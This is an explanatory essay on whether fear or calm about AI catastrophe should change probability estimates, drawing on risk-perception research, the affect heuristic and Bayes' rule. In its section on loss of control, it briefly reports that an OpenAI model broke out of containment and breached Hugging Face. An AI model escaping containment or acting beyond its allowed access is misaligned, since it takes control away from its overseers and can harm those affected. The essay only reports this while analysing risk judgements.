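# Should felt concern about AI risk count as evidence?

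## What felt concern is and what it could tell us

Felt concern about AI risk is the worry people feel about the harm advanced artificial intelligence could do. It is distinct from the probability they would give for that harm, since a person can calmly give a high probability or dread something they consider very unlikely. Two fields help address whether the worry should change the probability. Psychologists studying risk perception have examined since the 1970s how feelings shape people's judgements of hazards, and probability theory provides a rule for how much any observation should change a belief. The same question applies to calm and enthusiasm, since people also treat an absence of fear as a sign that little is wrong.

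An invented case shows the difficulty. In late 2025 a software engineer, Ruth, reads an argument that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control. She finds no flaw in it, puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten, and feels nothing. A year later she gives a new model a project she had set aside two weeks for. The model finishes it overnight, and she is frightened for days. If the model is better than she expected, she has learned that AI is advancing faster than she thought. If she had predicted a model about this good, her fear may show that she never really believed her one-in-ten estimate, or only that a vivid experience upset her.

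People do report such changes. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith writes that his "head" had accepted the argument for years, and that his "gut" became alarmed when he tried a new model. In a reply, *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, another writer describes coming to believe on a gut level what they already believed about AI risk.

### The terms

Felt concern is affect directed at a hazard. Psychologists use the word *affect* for the feeling that something is good or bad. *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2003) calls it a "faint whisper of emotion" and notes that a person may have it without being aware of it. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) counts as affect both moods, which are mild and have no particular object, and emotions, which are more intense and are about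 something.

Västfjäll and colleagues also separate affect by its cause. They imagine someone walking through a park on a sunny day, eating ice cream, when a charity worker shows them a photograph of a starving child. The feeling evoked by the photograph is *integral affect*, because the thing being judged causes it. The good mood from the weather is *incidental affect*, because the weather has nothing to do with the child. Both can change how much the walker gives. Ruth's fright at the finished project is integral to her judgement about AI. If she had also slept badly that week, her general edginess would be incidental. "Integral" describes only where a feeling comes from, so an integral feeling can still be unreliable. A phobic person's fear of flying is integral to flying, but it is a poor guide to whether the plane will crash.

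Ruth's one in ten is a *credence*, the probability a person gives to a claim. An *explicit model* is an estimate that sets out its steps and assumptions so that others can check them. Ruth would have had one if she had listed the steps leading to a catastrophe, given each a probability and calculated the total. Feelings tend to influence even explicit models. In a forum post, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, the writer recalls giving probabilities to 11 claims and calculating a risk of about 37.5%. That "seemed far too high", so the writer applied several further factors, for biases and for considerations outside the model, which cut the estimate to 3.38%, less than a tenth of what the 11 claims implied. Each factor may have been sensible, but the writer looked for them because of a reaction to the total.

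### Risk as feelings and risk as analysis

Ruth combines two ways of judging danger that Slovic calls *risk as feelings* and *risk as analysis*. The first is the fast, instinctive reaction to a threat, and the second is the use of logic, evidence and deliberate calculation. Slovic and colleagues say that for most of their evolutionary history people relied on feelings to judge whether an animal was safe to approach or water safe to drink, and invented the tools of analysis later, as life grew more complex.

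Slovic and colleagues argue that feeling and analysis always work together, and that people are unlikely to use analysis rationally without some guidance from affect. They reject the view that analysis is simply there to correct the mistakes that feeling makes. Much of the support comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose work Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) describe in *The affect heuristic*. Damasio studied patients with damage to one region at the front of the brain. They kept their intelligence, memory and capacity for logic, but could no longer attach feelings to the expected consequences of their actions, and they managed their lives badly.

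In one experiment, participants won or lost money by turning cards from any of four decks. Some decks offered large payoffs and occasional catastrophic losses. Healthy participants, and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, learned to avoid those decks. The patients with frontal damage kept choosing them and lost heavily. Their skin's electrical response was normal just after a win or a loss, so they did react to outcomes. But they lacked the response that other participants showed beforehand, while considering a dangerous deck.

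This is decent evidence that people need feelings to act on what they know, but much weaker evidence that a feeling about AI is accurate. The healthy participants had turned the cards many times and had already lost on the bad decks, whereas nobody has lived through a run of AI catastrophes. Slovic and colleagues similarly say that affect works well when experience lets people anticipate how they will like the consequences of a decision, and fails when the consequences turn out very different in character from what they expected.

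They also argue that a number means little to a person until some feeling attaches to it. This may describe Ruth's first year, when she could say "one in ten" and defend it but perhaps had not grasped it the way she would grasp a one-in-ten chance that her house would burn down.

### Four things a feeling might do

Researchers classify the functions of feelings in several ways. Schwarz (1989), in *Feelings as Information*, distinguishes the information feelings provide from the actions they motivate. The psychologist Ellen Peters, whose scheme Västfjäll and colleagues adopt, lists four roles: affect can inform a judgement, direct attention, motivate action, and provide a common scale for comparing unlike things. Pfister and Böhm (2008), in *The multiplicity of emotions*, instead list information, speed, relevance and commitment, and hold that "emotion" is a loose everyday word for several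 mechanisms with different functions.

A feeling can inform a person about the world or about their own mind, and the two need to be separated when asking whether it counts as evidence. The feeling might be evidence about the hazard, evidence about what the person already believes, a reason to investigate, or only a motive to act. Everyday cases show that a feeling can play one of these roles without playing the others.

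A retired mechanic hears a stranger's bus pull away and feels uneasy at the sound of its engine. Over the mechanic's long career, this kind of unease has coincided with real faults. The mechanic had no earlier opinion of this bus and, once it has gone, can't inspect it or do anything about it. The unease is still evidence about the hazard, because it should raise our estimate of the chance that the bus has a fault.

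Suppose a woman tells everyone that her brother will certainly repay a loan, and then feels very relieved when the money arrives. She can learn from her relief that she was less sure of him than she said, but the relief adds nothing to what she knows about the loan, because her bank statement already shows that he repaid it.

Some people worry on the way to the airport that they have left their passport at home. If a traveller worries on every trip and has always had the passport, the worry hardly changes the probability that it is missing. But the worry is still a useful prompt to look, because looking takes five seconds and a missing passport would ruin the holiday. The traveller already had these reasons to look, and the worry brings them to mind while there is still time to turn back.

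In the last case, fear is only a motive. Someone with a flying phobia knows and believes the safety record and has nothing left to look up, but still takes the train.

Ruth's fear could serve any of these functions, or more than one. Pfister and Böhm propose that fear is rational when people fear what is objectively to be feared. This standard works well for buses and planes, because someone can count the faults and crashes. When the size of a hazard is itself in dispute, the standard is still the right goal, but it gives people no way to tell whether they have met it.

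### How much an observation should move a belief

Probability theory has a general answer to what makes something evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. In this form Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of an observation, is a single multiplication:

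odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose fire breaks out in a flat on one evening in 1,000, so the odds of a fire this evening are 1 to 999. The smoke alarm sounds on 95% of evenings with a fire and on 1% of evenings without one, mostly because of burnt toast. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.01, which is 95. When the alarm sounds, the odds become 95 to 999, a probability of about 8.7%. A fire is now far more likely than before, but there is still probably no fire. Going to look is plainly right anyway, because it takes little effort and a fire could destroy everything.

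The alarm's silence is also evidence. It stays quiet on 5% of evenings with a fire and 99% of evenings without one, a ratio of about 0.05, so a quiet evening lowers the odds of a fire from 1 to 999 to roughly 1 to 19,800. If the battery is dead, the alarm is silent whether or not there is a fire, so the ratio is 1 and the silence is not evidence. An alarm that sounds every evening provides no evidence either, however loud it is.

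Fear and calm enter the rule in the same place as the alarm and its silence. Ruth should ask how probable her fright would be if AI is on course for catastrophe, and how probable if it is not. If any model that fluent would have frightened her in either case, the ratio is close to 1 and her credence should not change. Her earlier calm needs the same check, because someone who cannot picture a hazard may stay calm whether or not it is real, like an alarm with no battery. The arithmetic is no harder than for the flat, but Ruth has no equivalent of the 95% and the 1%, which came from counting evenings.

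### Which danger, and why the question is pressing now

The concern discussed here is that AI could cause a catastrophe, rather than that it could affect people's jobs or electricity bills. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives the two broad routes that experts usually have in mind: people use very powerful AI as a weapon, or people lose control of it. Loss of control is harder to judge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. On its face, the European wording could cover a failure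 that someone quickly and easily fixes, while the other definition could not.

People also mean different things by "catastrophe", and forecasts depend on the definition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median expert gave a 5% chance by 2050 if AI advances rapidly and 1% if it advances slowly. Someone who is "worried about an AI disaster" might have either event in mind, and their worry can't count as evidence for a claim until we know which event they mean.

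No one can check any of these figures against a record. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that existential risks from AI have no history of repeated events, so ignorance matters more than randomness. Lohn cites a study in which concerned forecasters and sceptics gave probabilities that differed by a factor of 250. Researchers can use simulations as a substitute for a record. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), a risk score for 13 leading models correlated strongly (r = 0.84) with how often each model failed in simulated scenarios. The paper notes that nobody can safely observe a real loss of control, which is why it needed simulations and why the correlation cannot show how well failure in a simulation predicts failure outside one.

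Governments will have to make decisions about AI risk without better data. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities that loss of control would require. Axios reported in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) that by late July an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The breach was not a catastrophe, but it made the danger easier to picture. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released.

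With so little to count, relying on the probabilities that experts state may not keep feelings out of the assessment. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN, in remarks quoted by Axios, that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling." If he is even partly right, the published numbers already reflect some of the experts' fear or calm, so they are not a fully independent test of those feelings. A reader who raises an expert's estimate because it is frightening may be counting the same feeling twice.

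## How liking or disliking a technology changes estimates of its risk

If the probabilities that experts publish partly reflect their feelings, it matters whether those feelings raise or lower the estimates. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested the effect of broadly liking or disliking a technology, a much milder feeling than fear. People who like a technology tend to judge it safer and more useful than people who dislike it, and new information about its usefulness can change how dangerous people think it is.

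In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) explain this by a mental shortcut, the *affect heuristic*. People attach good and bad feelings to their images of things. The words "nuclear power" might call up cooling towers, a documentary about Chernobyl and a low electricity bill, and together these leave a pleasant or unpleasant impression. Someone asked how risky nuclear power is could try to remember accident rates, but it is much easier to consult that impression. If it is unpleasant, they answer "very risky". When asked about benefits, they consult the same impression and answer "not very beneficial".

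Suppose two people know the same facts about food preservatives, and those facts justify rating both the risk and the benefit 5 out of 10. One of them likes preservatives, so he rates the risk 4 and the benefit 6. The other dislikes them and rates the risk 6 and the benefit 4. A researcher who collected many such ratings would find that perceived risk falls as perceived benefit rises, even though everyone had the same information.

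Finucane and colleagues hypothesize that actual risk and benefit probably rise together, because societies tolerate danger from things they need and tend to ban things that are dangerous and nearly useless. They do not measure this, and cigarettes are an obvious exception. So when people rate many different hazards and judge the riskier ones less beneficial, their ratings may partly reflect accurate knowledge. A test that keeps the hazard the same and changes something else is more informative.

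### Experiments with time limits and new information

Alhakami and Slovic (1994) had already found that the inverse relation was linked to people's general evaluation of a hazard. People tended to rate the risks of an activity low and its benefits high if they liked it, and the opposite if they disliked it. But as Finucane and colleagues point out, the participants might have reached these ratings by thinking. A participant rating the risk of X-rays could consider the dangers, subtract the medical benefits and report the difference. People who reported net risk and net benefit in this way would produce an inverse relation even if affect played no part.

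This kind of subtraction takes time, so Finucane and colleagues limited how long some participants had to answer. They showed 54 psychology students at the University of Western Australia the names of 23 items, such as cars, chemical plants and alcoholic drinks, and asked how risky and how beneficial each was for Australian society. Twenty-eight of the students had 5.2 seconds per item, while an on-screen clock turned from green to red and a beep sounded until they answered. The other 26 could take as long as they liked. If people consult their feelings when they cannot deliberate, the inverse relation should be stronger in the hurried group.

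The inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit was stronger under time pressure, though how clearly depends on the calculation. Correlations range from −1, a perfect inverse relation, to +1. For each item, the researchers correlated risk with benefit across students, to see whether, for example, students who rated alcohol more beneficial also rated it less risky. The average correlation over the 23 items was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcohol, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07. The researchers also correlated each student's own risk and benefit ratings across 21 items, leaving out cigarettes and solar power, whose extreme ratings had a large influence. These correlations averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference that was only marginally significant (p = 0.05 on a one-tailed test).

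This is fairly weak evidence for the affect heuristic. The groups were small, and the time limit reduced the average time per rating by only about a second. Time pressure might also make people think more crudely without making them rely more on feelings.

The team's other experiment changed what people knew. Over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated all three technologies again. One group read that the risks were high, a second that they were low, a third that the benefits were high and a fourth that they were low. Each text discussed only risks or only benefits.

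The low-risk text on nuclear power, for example, described the industry's safety record and its federal inspectors but didn't mention any benefits of nuclear power. Students who read it lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02.

Three technologies and four kinds of text gave 12 such comparisons. Across them, changes in the judgement that the text addressed correlated at −0.75 with changes in the other judgement. Individual students were much less consistent. The texts moved the intended judgement in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other judgement moved as the affect heuristic predicts 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. The heuristic therefore describes group tendencies much better than it predicts an individual's response.

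### A larger replication and its exception

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment using the same texts, with 1,552 participants, half from the United States and half from the United Kingdom. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis because it gives the hoped-for answer. The correlation across the 12 comparisons was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. These correlations are so strong partly because each comparison averages over nearly 200 people, which hides most of the variation between individuals.

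The average changes show more clearly how far people moved. The table shows them for the judgement that the text did not discuss, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Message of the text | Other judgement | Change the heuristic predicts | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

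The last row is the exception. People who read that a technology had few benefits lowered their benefit ratings, so they had taken in the message, but they did not rate the technology as riskier. Two of the 12 comparisons in the original experiment also failed to fit the prediction, and both involved low-benefit texts.

Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a small benefit may be too dull to change how people feel, whereas news about danger is not. They also suggest that participants may know that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous, since people have little reason to tolerate ones that are. If so, this knowledge would partly cancel the effect of their feelings.

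### Net judgements and remembered cases

The replication makes it very likely that learning about a technology's benefits can change how risky people judge it to be, and that learning about its risks can change how beneficial they judge it to be. Efendic and colleagues acknowledge that neither their experiment nor the original showed that feelings cause these changes, and that a more cognitive explanation remains plausible.

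The experiment with the texts does less to rule out net judgement than Finucane and colleagues suggest. Someone whose benefit rating is benefit minus risk would raise it on learning that the risk is low, as the students did. Finucane and colleagues reasoned that someone thinking analytically would leave the benefit rating alone after reading only about risk, but that is true only of someone who rates the two separately.

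In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) checked this more directly by analysing ratings of 64 activities by 575 Swedish adults. Some participants rated only the risks, others only the benefits, and the rest both. If netting produced the inverse relation between risk and benefit ratings, the relation should be weaker when each person rates only one. The correlation across activities was −0.86 when different people supplied the two ratings and −0.85 when the same people supplied both. This counts against netting, but not decisively, because the activities ranged from taking cocaine to drinking water, and accurate ratings of them would also produce a strong inverse relation.

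The same researchers gave 41 students the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious answer that is wrong. Students who did well on it showed a weaker inverse relation between their judgments of risk and benefit, even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. This fits the idea that the heuristic produces a first reaction, which some people then stop to check. The study needs repeating because it had few students and the result was only just significant.

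Efendic and colleagues raise the simpler possibility that participants take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". If so, some participants never estimated danger, and the experiments are better evidence about the wording of rating scales than about beliefs. Asking for the probability of a specific event would reduce this problem.

Another rival explanation is that people judge risk by the cases they can remember, which psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) tested it against the affect heuristic in *How Do People Judge Risks*. They gave 33 students in Basel every pair from a list of 24 cancers and asked which of the two killed more people in Switzerland. They also asked how many deaths from each cancer the students could recall among family, friends and acquaintances, and had them rate features that make a hazard dreadful, such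 as being certain to kill. Where both measures favoured one cancer over the other, recalled deaths predicted 74% of the answers and dread predicted 54%. Recalled deaths also picked out the cancer that was actually deadlier about 71% of the time, while dread did no better than chance.

The gap between dread and recall closed when Pachur and colleagues asked other students which of two causes of death carried the higher *risk*, using a wider range of causes that included accidents and homicide. Dread predicted 77% of the answers and recall 79%, a difference that could easily be chance. The two also predicted about equally well how much public money students would spend to prevent a single death. Many students seemed to use both. For questions about the number of deaths, 35% of students best fitted a rule of relying on recalled deaths and using dread only if those did not decide the answer.

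This suggests that affect may have an unusually large influence on judgements about AI catastrophe. Nobody has lost a friend or relative in one, so people cannot judge the risk by recalling deaths among people they know, and they have more reason to rely on how they feel. But Pachur and colleagues measured their students' memories and dread without changing either, so they could not show that dread caused any of the answers. Efendic and colleagues cite later work by Efendic (2021) in which changing what people recalled affected their risk judgements more than changing their affect did. Still, affect explains better than recall why praising a technology's benefits lowers its perceived risk, unless pleasant facts also make accidents harder to recall.

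### Perceived risks and benefits of AI

Surveys have found the same inverse relation in judgements about AI. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,100 people broadly representative of the German population. Each participant saw 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next decade, such as "AI promotes innovation", and rated each one for its risk to them personally, its usefulness, and how positive or negative it would be, among other things. Statements rated riskier on average tended to be rated less useful (r = −0.52). Participants who gave higher risk ratings on average also tended to give lower usefulness ratings (r = −0.64).

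Both correlations could arise without any influence from feelings. Some statements describe obvious harms, such as "AI is misused by criminals", which participants gave the highest risk rating of all. People can see that this would be dangerous and would not benefit them without relying on an affect heuristic. Each participant also saw a different random selection of statements, and anyone who drew many harmful ones would have a high average for risk and a low one for benefit. This would explain some of the correlation across participants, though probably not all of it.

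The median participant finished in under ten minutes. That left less than eight seconds for each of the 75 ratings, and less still after the questions on age, education and personality. The answers are probably closer to first impressions than to considered estimates.

Experts show a weaker relation between perceived risk and benefit. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares the German sample with 119 academics who work on AI and rated the same statements. The correlation among the academics was −0.30, less than half as strong as among the public. The academics may well have more specific facts to draw on, but the weaker correlation doesn't show that knowledge frees people from the affect heuristic. They also rated AI as less risky and more useful than the public did, as the heuristic would predict for people who like AI, and people who choose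 to work on AI have obvious reasons to like it.

Ratings differ between countries in the same way. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which used the same statements with 112 volunteers, participants from China saw less risk and more benefit than those from Germany. The volunteers were mostly young and recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so they do not represent either country. In PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, Brauner says the gloomy German ratings might reflect national culture or the choice of topics.

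Many people nevertheless see AI as both risky and beneficial. Ding, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Risk Reduction*, analysed interviews with 6,617 adults across China, who on average rated AI's benefits at 4.97 out of 7 and its risks at 4.50. These averages are compatible with an inverse relation, because the people who saw the most benefit could still have seen the least risk. But people who scored higher on AI literacy saw both more benefit and more risk, as did people who were generally readier to trust automated systems, though to a much smaller extent. If liking alone determined the answers, groups that saw more benefit should have seen less risk.

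Ding and colleagues also found that people who saw more risk were slightly more willing to accept AI (r = 0.11). *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions* reports a similarly surprising link between higher perceived risk and a more favourable attitude to medical AI. One explanation is that people who take an interest in a technology learn about its dangers as well as its uses.

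The German and Chinese surveys may disagree partly because their questions took different forms. Ding and colleagues asked how far people agreed with a series of statements about benefits and risks, so anyone who tends to agree with statements in general will score high on both. Brauner and colleagues asked people to place each development between two opposites, such as "useful" and "useless". People may also recall facts when asked more specific questions, but rely on an impression when given a single scale. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) asked 488 Germans about using AI for legal advice and for settling disputes. The respondents named both risks and benefits and weighed them against each other. Kieslich and colleagues point out that a general risk rating doesn't show the reasons for it.

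None of these surveys can show that liking or disliking AI changes how dangerous people think it is, because the researchers did not change anyone's feelings or information. Brauner and colleagues did ask how positive or negative each development would be, which is close to asking whether people liked it. Average ratings of risk and benefit together accounted for about 96% of the variation in this answer between statements. We would see this if people derived both ratings from an overall feeling, but also if they judged risk and benefit first and then combined them into a verdict, which is how Brauner and colleagues treat the data.

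A person may dislike AI because they have concluded that it is dangerous. *On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception*, a study of attitudes to climate change, notes that much of the research assumes that affect drives perceived risk and not the other way round. Other characteristics, such as age, could also influence ratings of both risk and benefit. In the German survey, older people saw more risk and less benefit.

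A better test would repeat the nuclear power experiment with AI as the subject. Researchers could ask people for the probability that humanity loses control of AI, give half of them a text about AI's medical uses that doesn't mention control, and then ask everyone again. If estimates fell more among the people who read the text, reading about AI's medical uses would have lowered their estimates.

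### Enthusiasm and dislike

Until someone runs that test, the experiments on other technologies are the best guide, and they apply to optimists as much as to pessimists. If Ruth, the engineer whose new model finished two weeks' work overnight, had been delighted instead of frightened, she might have cut her estimate of catastrophe from one in ten to one in twenty without noticing why. But the finished project was, if anything, a reason to raise her estimate, because it is evidence that the model is capable, and a system needs to be capable before it can escape human control.

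A colleague of Ruth's might hate AI because companies trained it on artists' work without paying them, and therefore raise their estimate of its risk from one in twenty to one in ten. The artists' complaint may be fair, but it has little bearing on whether people will be able to control a powerful system.

The experimental evidence is better for Ruth's mistake than for her colleague's. In the replication by Efendic and colleagues, praising a technology's benefits lowered its perceived risk, but playing the benefits down did not raise it. The colleague's anger is probably stronger than any feeling a dull text about usefulness would produce, so it might still raise a risk estimate. Alhakami and Slovic's findings fit that, but they observed people's existing likes and dislikes and did not change them. Anyone who uses the affect heuristic to dismiss worried people, but not enthusiastic ones,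 is applying it where the experimental evidence is weaker.

It is hard to say how much liking or disliking a technology would change a probability estimate. A fall of 0.62 on a ten-point scale does not convert into percentage points, and the participants re-rated the technologies soon after reading a short text. Someone who has studied AI risk for years may have a more settled view, or may have built that view on an initial liking or dislike.

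It is sometimes reasonable to link a technology's benefits to its risks. A self-driving car that often crashes is less useful because it is dangerous, and someone who learns that AI systems have become more reliable has good reason to think them both more useful and safer. But a fact should change an estimate of risk only if it is relevant to the hazard. A person who becomes less worried on hearing that AI detects tumours early should be able to explain how this makes a powerful system easier to shut down. If they can't, they should go back to their earlier estimate. The same applies to someone who becomes more worried after reading that the head of an AI company is unpleasant, unless the unpleasantness makes the company more likely to cut corners on safety.

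## Why the strength of fear tracks probability poorly

People's fear often doesn't rise and fall with the probability of a hazard. Something unrelated to the hazard may have upset them, or they may be picturing how bad the outcome would be without taking in how likely it is. They may also feel very little because the hazard is so abstract or so large. This mismatch can mislead people because fear feels like a warning, and it is natural to assume that a stronger fear means a more likely danger. Mildly liking or disliking a technology can also shift a risk estimate, but hardly anyone would mistake that feeling for a warning.

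### Fear with an unrelated cause

In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Johnson and Tversky had some people read a short newspaper story about someone's death before estimating how many people die each year from various causes. They gave higher estimates than people who had not read such a story, and they did so for causes of death in general, including those unrelated to the story. A story about a fatal fire might reasonably raise estimates of deaths from fire, but not of deaths from unrelated causes. A sad story with no death or danger in it had much the same effect, and a happy story lowered the estimates.

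The stories therefore seem to have worked by changing readers' mood, not by informing them. Ruth, the engineer frightened by her new model, can use this as a rough check on her fear. If she has also become more worried about burglars and her father's health this week, her bad nights are probably contributing to her fear of AI, but they are a less likely explanation if only her worry about AI has grown.

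Johnson and Tversky's result suggests that any bad mood makes the world look more dangerous. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, argued that the effect depends on the mood, because fear comes with a sense of uncertainty and little control, while anger comes with a sense of certainty and control. Angry people gave optimistic estimates of risk, as Lerner and Keltner had predicted, and preferred risky choices, while fearful people gave pessimistic estimates and preferred safe choices. This was true whether people were fearful or angry by disposition or the researchers had made them so. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports the same pattern in a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans after the attacks of September 2001.

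*Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) reports a preregistered replication of the first three of Lerner and Keltner's four experiments, with 780 American online workers. The researchers measured how fearful, angry and happy each person generally was, then asked participants to compare their own chances of 23 life events, such as having a heart attack or doubling their income within ten years, with those of other workers of the same age and gender.

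More fearful people were more pessimistic about their own prospects (r = −0.39), and happier people were more optimistic (r = 0.46). The result for anger is harder to interpret. Before any adjustment, angrier people were slightly more pessimistic (r = −0.15). Anger was associated with optimism, as Lerner and Keltner had predicted, only after Lu and colleagues adjusted for fear and happiness. That adjustment is reasonable because angry people also tend to be fearful and unhappy.

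Other predictions failed. Fearful people were no more cautious than others when choosing between a safe and a risky programme against a pandemic (r = −0.03). When the researchers looked only at bad events, the ones most like an AI catastrophe, angrier people were more pessimistic even after the adjustment. Lu and colleagues also measured hope, which is pleasant but, like fear, involves uncertainty and little control. The theory implied that hopeful people would be pessimistic about ambiguous events, but they were optimistic. Chambers (2024), who oversaw the peer review, titled his recommendation *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*.

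The link between fear and pessimistic estimates therefore held up in a good test, while the claim that anger has the opposite effect looks less certain. But Lu and colleagues did not try to make anyone afraid, so their results don't show that fear causes pessimism. For example, a man whose father and brother both had heart attacks has good reason to be anxious and to expect one himself. The evidence for causation comes from the experiments that changed people's moods, and it is stronger for estimates than for choices. Lu and colleagues mention a recent meta-analysis that found no evidence that fear from an unrelated source affects decisions under risk.

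People who discuss AI risk online sometimes argue that much of the alarm about AI also has an unrelated cause. A racing heart and quick breathing prepare a person to fight or run in the next few minutes, but most people can do nothing in that time to make advanced AI safer. They infer that someone whose heart races at the thought of AI is reacting to some older pain rather than to their real situation. The person finds this pain unbearable and avoids it by thinking about an external threat. AI suits this purpose because there is always another argument to read, and the person uses the reading as an alcoholic uses drink. On this view, they will judge the danger badly until they deal with the pain.

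Some people who were once terrified of AI recognise themselves in this description. Others say they expect AI to wipe out humanity but have never felt bodily alarm about it, so the belief doesn't always come from such alarm.

The argument's first step is weak. A woman waiting ten days for a biopsy result may feel her heart pound when she thinks about it, although nothing she does in the next few minutes will change it. Her body's reaction is useless, but the lump caused it, and the reaction does not show that the lump is harmless.

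Suppose the diagnosis is right about someone, and he would be just as frightened if AI were perfectly safe. His fear then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so he should ignore it and return to the estimate he would have given without it, which need not be low. If a miserable month raised his estimate of catastrophe from 10% to 20%, he should return to 10%. He has no reason to go down to 2%, because his misery isn't evidence either way about whether AI is safe. People who make the argument often accept this, and say that AI may well be dangerous anyway.

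The origin of his fear can still matter because it may have determined what he read. If he spent the month looking only for frightening articles, his collection of arguments is unbalanced even if each one is sound, and he should look for the best case on the other side. Someone who avoids the subject because it upsets them has the same problem in reverse. Calm can also have an unrelated cause, as Johnson and Tversky's happy story suggests. If a colleague of Ruth's finds that AI seems less dangerous after two weeks on a beach, the holiday has provided no evidence that the risk is lower.

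### Fear that barely responds to probability

Even when AI itself is what frightens someone, the strength of their fear may depend on how bad a catastrophe would be and very little on how likely it is. The best-known demonstration is by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, or some chance of losing $20. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the median answers in *Probability Neglect* (2002):

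| Outcome to avoid | Payment at a 1% chance | Payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of losing money as to avoid a 1% chance, but less than one and a half times as much when the risk was a shock. If $10 is a fair price for avoiding a 99% chance of a shock, avoiding a 1% chance is worth about ten cents, yet people offered about $7.

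Rottenstreich and Hsee's explanation is that some outcomes evoke much stronger feelings than others, even when they are worth the same amount of money. A person who imagines the shock feels bad straight away, and the image is the same whether the chance is 1% or 99%. In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues describe a similar pattern in physical arousal. When volunteers waited for a possible shock, their arousal depended on how strong they expected it to be, and the probability made little difference unless it was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that fear also depends on how vividly people can picture an outcome and how soon it might happen.

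The payments have a simpler explanation. People can multiply twenty dollars by the probability, but a shock has no price, so they have to guess one. Someone with no idea what avoiding a shock is worth might write down a few dollars whether the probability is low or high, without being especially afraid.

The replication record is also poor. In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Most preferred the money when they were certain to get their choice, but most preferred the kiss when the chance was only 1%. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this experiment in *Many Labs 2*, which retested well-known findings on thousands of people. They found a small but statistically significant effect in the opposite direction (d = −0.08), according to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas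 of replications. This counts against the general theory that strong feelings make people ignore probability. It is weaker evidence about fear, because a kiss is something people want and the project did not repeat the experiment with shocks.

Sunstein uses the term *probability neglect* for reacting to how bad an outcome would be while barely responding to how likely it is. People can do this without overestimating the probability. The people who would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock had been told the chance was 1%, but knowing this had little effect on their answer. Probability neglect becomes a source of error when people infer the probability from how frightened they are.

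Suppose one of Ruth's friends puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 50%. If both picture the same catastrophe, they may be about equally afraid, and nobody could tell from their fear who gave which estimate. Fear may therefore not fall when it should. If Ruth reads convincing research on controlling AI systems and lowers her estimate from 10% to 1%, she may remain just as frightened. Her fear would not be a good reason to doubt the new estimate.

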